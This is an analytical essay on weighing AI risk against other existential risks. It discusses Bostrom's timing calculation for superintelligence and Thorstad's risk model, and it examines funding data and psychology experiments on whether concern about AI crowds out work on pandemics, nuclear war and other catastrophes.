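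Economists have found reasons to expect some benefit from faster technological progress. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that halting progress isn't safe once any dangerous technology exists. In an earlier version (2024), they explain that faster progress makes people richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. It also shortens the time we spend at each level of technology. If a weapon creates a 1 in 1,000 risk each year until someone invents a defence, halving the wait roughly halves the total risk.

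Their result is about speeding up all technology equally, and they make an exception for cases where the acceleration itself creates danger or policy fails badly. It doesn't support speeding up AI development while AI safety work stays at its old pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject, as a general rule, the argument that we should work only on alignment because an aligned superintelligence could solve our other problems, though they take it seriously. Some dangers will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

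They also expect success on one problem to make success on others more likely. For instance, AI that helped people reason better together would help governments avoid several kinds of mistake. This means the risks are not independent, although the survival formula assumes they are. If we get through the transition to advanced AI because our institutions are careful, those institutions will probably also handle pandemics well. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth somewhat more than the formula implies, since the future it saves would be safer than average.

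### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In his own paper, Bostrom instead considers when launching a superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure ageing and most diseases.

In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

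(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Besides comparing launching AI now with never launching it, Bostrom considers waiting for it to become safer. He finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. Waiting makes little sense if safety work is very slow, because people die in the meantime for almost no gain in safety. A short wait is enough if the work is very fast. The best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a pace between these extremes.

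He expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Olle Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom still considers extinction a real possibility but thinks the potential gains are large enough to outweigh a fairly large risk. This conclusion depends on counting only the interests of existing people. An individual with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, far more than the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. Replacing 0.1% with 2.5% in the timing rule above raises the acceptable AI risk at launch from 1% to 20%.

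Ordinary deaths are not existential catastrophes, so someone who mainly wants to protect humanity's future should use the lower figure and wait longer. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper should have made clear from the start how heavily its conclusion depends on its assumptions. Bostrom does explicitly limit his analysis, and in a note on the online version he says he had planned to cover the case for minimising existential risk but might never do so. His short delays therefore do not show how humanity should divide its effort among existential risks.

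### Thorstad's doubts about reducing any of these risks

Thorstad thinks people overestimate the value of work to reduce existential risk. Many of them believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically important, but he argues that the first belief undermines the second.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, v, and assumes the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

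v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like ours. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts the risk by a fraction f, but only in this century. It raises our chance of surviving the century by f × r. If we survive, this century and all later ones are together worth v / r. We multiply the two and get

f × r × v / r = f × v.

Halving this century's extinction risk is worth half a century of human life, whether that risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, there is more to prevent but less of a future to protect, because something else will probably kill us in a later century.

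Reducing this century's risk can be far more valuable if we are living through what Thorstad calls a time of perils, in which risk is high now but will soon become very low. He calculates the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming that risk stays at 20% per century until that period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
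| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the case for reducing risk depends on whether humanity will soon reach lasting safety, which Thorstad doubts. He sees no detailed account of how humanity would become wise enough to lower the risk that much. He also questions whether richer societies will make themselves safe by spending more on safety, because new technology drives the worst risks and can make safety measures dangerous too. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper, Thorstad thinks that settling other planets wouldn't protect us much from engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

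In one reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. This uncertainty greatly affects the average, because even a 10% chance that two dangerous centuries would be followed by a risk of 0.01% would by itself make the 10% cut worth 16 centuries. But the chance could also be much smaller than 10%. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example of how low the risk must be for long-term survival. Even with a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would be only about 0.005%.

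If Thorstad is right, every project that reduces extinction risk this century loses the same proportion of its value. Like an unavoidable filter, this favours helping people today over preventing extinction, but it doesn't favour work on asteroids over work on AI.

An aligned superintelligence may be an exception, because it might shorten the dangerous period from 50 centuries to two by helping to prevent wars and stop new diseases. Thorstad's table shows that shortening the period this much can make a cut in this century's risk over a thousand times as valuable. Thorstad mentions in a footnote that superintelligence might shorten the period, but leaves the idea aside as too complicated for one paper. One reader of Harris's summary objected that this idea is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another thought it far from proven and was glad that the paper had stuck to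 one subject, but came to agree that the idea deserved more than a footnote.

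## Whether concern about AI takes attention and money from other risks

Concern about AI may already be leading people to neglect other dangers. Sotos thinks fears of superintelligence distract people from the misuse of biotechnology. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people argue about risk in public, cites critics in the Washington Post who complained that those who fear AI obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

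Concern about AI takes money or attention from other risks only if spending on pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids, or worry about them, is lower than it would have been without that concern. A rise in spending on AI safety doesn't show this by itself, and neither does a fall in the share spent on other risks. If a foundation gives $10 million each to AI and pandemics one year, then $90 million to AI and $30 million to pandemics the next, the share for pandemics falls from half to a quarter, but pandemic researchers have three times as much money.

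Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes two ways that research on extreme AI risks and research on AI's present harms could affect each other. If they share a fixed pool of money and attention, one field's gain is the other's loss. But interest in one field may also make people care more about the wider subject, so that both grow. The same two possibilities exist for AI and pandemics.

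### Public budgets and private donors

Governments pay for most planetary defence, including NASA's asteroid search and the DART and Hera missions. People who donate to AI safety don't control these budgets, so their choice of cause doesn't take money from the asteroid search. The same goes for most spending on infectious disease. When the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated how effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers) spend their money, it left out donors from outside the movement. Including them might have meant counting billions of dollars spent on causes such as global health, pandemic prevention and climate change.

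Concern about AI could still affect public budgets indirectly, for example if ministers have time for only one unfamiliar danger. But AI competes with other risks much more directly for money from the few private donors who try to prevent existential catastrophes. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the foundation began working on AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested.

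The field was still tiny two years later. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much 13 of the main funders give, based on public figures and Manifund's best guesses. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, roughly 200 times the 2017 figure. These totals count some money twice because some funders give through others, but that can't explain much of the growth.

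### How the shares moved

The first row of the table comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), whose author calls the estimates extremely rough. The other rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Year | Donors | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
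| 2019 | All effective altruist donors | $40 million | $41 million | 49% |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $30 million | 85% |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | 84% |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September | roughly 85% |

Between 2019 and 2024, AI went from half of this money to most of it, while the amount for biosecurity fell by about a quarter. This is weak evidence that AI took money from biosecurity, because the 2019 figure includes donors besides Coefficient Giving and is mostly a three-year average. Averaging reduces the distortion from any single large grant.

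Since 2024, grants for AI safety and biosecurity have grown at almost the same rate. Biosecurity grants rose at least fivefold in under two years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about AI takes money from pandemic work. Some of the money for pandemic work may even come from people concerned about AI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, expects to give about $250 million through its AI programme in 2026, by Manifund's estimate, and that programme includes defences against biological threats. Someone who fears that AI will help people make viruses has a reason to fund better masks and ways of detecting new diseases, which would also help against a virus made without AI.

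Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the foundation has traditionally tried to move money towards whichever area would do the most good with the next dollar, until the next dollar would do equal good in every area. With a fixed budget, if the foundation came to value AI work more highly, it would therefore give less to something else. The letter says it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions".

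But the foundation's budget isn't fixed. It gave over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, at least 50% more than the year before, and AI safety can account for at most about 55% of the increase. Nearly all its funds have larger budgets in 2026. The Next Web reports that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Much of that money wouldn't exist without AI, so spending it on AI safety wouldn't take money from work on asteroids.

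Concern about AI can take money from another cause even while that cause's budget grows. If Coefficient Giving would have given $250 million to biosecurity in 2026 without any concern about AI risk, that concern has cost biosecurity up to $100 million, even though biosecurity has more money than ever. Nobody outside the foundation can check how much it would have given, and the people inside it may not know either.

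At a 2020 meeting of leading figures in effective altruism, attendees gave their ideal division of the movement's money and labour, which 80,000 Hours compared with its estimate of the actual one. They wanted AI to get 28% instead of 13%, and global poverty to get 9% instead of 30%. They would have left biosecurity almost unchanged (9% instead of 8%) and taken only one point from other catastrophic risks (4% instead of 5%). The increase for AI would therefore have come mainly from global poverty, which raises its own moral questions but isn't a distraction from other existential risks. Many attendees worked for organisations focused on the distant future, so other effective altruists may have wanted something different.

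### Nuclear war and general preparedness

Nuclear war and general disaster preparedness have received less funding than biosecurity. In 2019, effective altruists gave about $11 million to catastrophic risks other than AI and pandemics, more than a quarter of what they gave to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributed about $34 million in 2025, favours AI much more heavily. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that, across the fund's 89 recommended organisations, 86% of the money went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and about 0.5%, or $161,000, to all other catastrophic risks.

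The post's author thinks this fund used to give more to work on nuclear war and general resilience, but had not analysed earlier years as closely. The author also noticed that many organisations the fund had supported before had switched to working mainly on AI in the last year or two. This is closer to what the critics describe than anything in the totals, because the same people moved from working on one danger to working on another. We can't tell from this whether they switched to get funding or because they had changed their minds about which danger was greater.

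General funds have also moved towards AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, closed in August 2026, and a Transformative AI Fund replaced it. The outgoing managers partly blamed friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work, so a preference for AI may not have been the main reason. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed over $1 million to AI projects in six months. The donor adviser Longview Philanthropy still runs a nuclear weapons fund and helped launch a $10 million group to revive nuclear philanthropy. That $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety this year.

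The most direct check on whether AI takes money from other risks is a quick sorting of Open Philanthropy's grants by category, in Jacco's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*. Jacco found that AI received more money than in the previous five years or so, while other long-term risks received about the same. On these figures, the extra money for AI was either new or came from causes such as global health.

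A commenter doubted this because ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear winter, had shrunk drastically, and two research groups on catastrophic risk had also shrunk, though less severely. The commenter asked where the money was going if not to the best-known organisations in the field. Jacco replied that the figures covered only one funder and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Both could easily be right. Money could have moved from general preparedness to biosecurity without changing the total, and small groups that relied on the smaller funds could have lost funding when those funds turned to AI.

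Competition for people may now matter more than competition for money. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, and Manifund counts 43 of the 119 staff who work on Coefficient Giving's grants as members of AI teams. A policy analyst or a good manager can work on either AI or pandemics, though a virologist can't easily become an AI researcher. According to 80,000 Hours, 18% of the most committed effective altruists worked on AI in 2019, 4% on biosecurity and 10% on other catastrophic risks. Those shares are a useful baseline, but the movement's 2020 survey did not include the question.

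### Experiments on AI headlines

The best-known experiments on distraction compare AI's extreme risks with the harms it does today. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read the same number about its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

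Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance given how many effects the researchers tested.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that the evidence for distraction was not consistent. People in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

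Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against a simple version of the claim that talk of AI extinction distracts from AI's present harms, but the distraction argument here is about other existential risks. People might stay concerned about AI bias after reading a headline about extinction because both are about AI, and that connection wouldn't sustain concern about nuclear war or asteroids. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other societal issues, but the main text of their article doesn't report the result. Participants answered just after reading a few headlines, and they could rate every danger highly because they didn't have to choose between them. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

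Häggström mentions two earlier studies that also did not find concern about AI's extreme risks crowding out concern about its present harms. Friedrich (2023) found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to dealing with present harms. Grunewald (2023) found that after two open letters about extreme AI risks in spring 2023, attention and resources for work on present harms rose over the rest of the year. But that rise could also have happened because ChatGPT and GPT-4 made people more interested in everything to do with AI.

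The public may also worry less about extinction from AI than critics assume, which would make that worry less likely to distract from other risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists have tested the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, according to which people have limited emotional resources for worry, so they become less worried about other threats when they become more worried about one. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test because it gave people a major new worry within weeks.

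Studies of whether COVID-19 reduced concern about climate change had mixed results. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the residents had become less concerned about climate change, which the residents considered a bigger threat than COVID-19. Climate worry fell slightly in a panel of 7,998 Norwegians between January 2020 and January 2021, while another study found that it rose in several European countries.

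*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) may explain why the results differ. As people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but didn't worry less about them. For existential risks, a loss of attention could be more serious than a loss of worry, because a minister who still fears nuclear war but no longer has time for meetings about it will do less to prevent it.

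Concern about one risk can also reduce support for policies on another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who heard about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who heard only about climate change. But it also cites a German experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

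Their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023 shows that people can worry about a lot at once. About 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% of the whole sample were rather or very worried about experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. No one surveyed the same people before the invasion, so we can't tell whether they used to worry more.

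AI has disrupted most people's lives far less than a war or a pandemic, so it presumably displaces less of their worry about other risks. But the public may be the wrong group to study, because a few dozen grantmakers decide where most existential-risk philanthropy goes, and many of them spend much of their time thinking about AI.

### What nobody has measured

No study described here measured whether concern about AI reduces concern about pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing people, ideally officials and foundation staff, the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi used, then asking them to divide a sum of money among several existential risks. With a fixed sum, any gain for AI has to be a loss for something else, so they would need a second version in which participants could also choose how much to give in total.

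The effect on funding is harder to measure because published grant records are incomplete. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) introduced a website that gathers the published grants of the major effective altruist funders, so anyone can see how much of those grants goes to each risk. But in November 2026, Coefficient Giving's public list was still missing its largest AI safety grant, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution.

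Even complete lists of grants would show only what funders paid for. To find out what AI work displaced, researchers would need the applications that funders rejected, the reasons for rejecting them, and the budgets that staff working on other risks requested but didn't get. They could then check whether good proposals on nuclear war or pandemics became harder to fund at foundations that turned to AI than at foundations that didn't. Career histories would show how many people left work on another existential risk for AI, whether anyone replaced them, and how many people came to AI from outside existential risk work.
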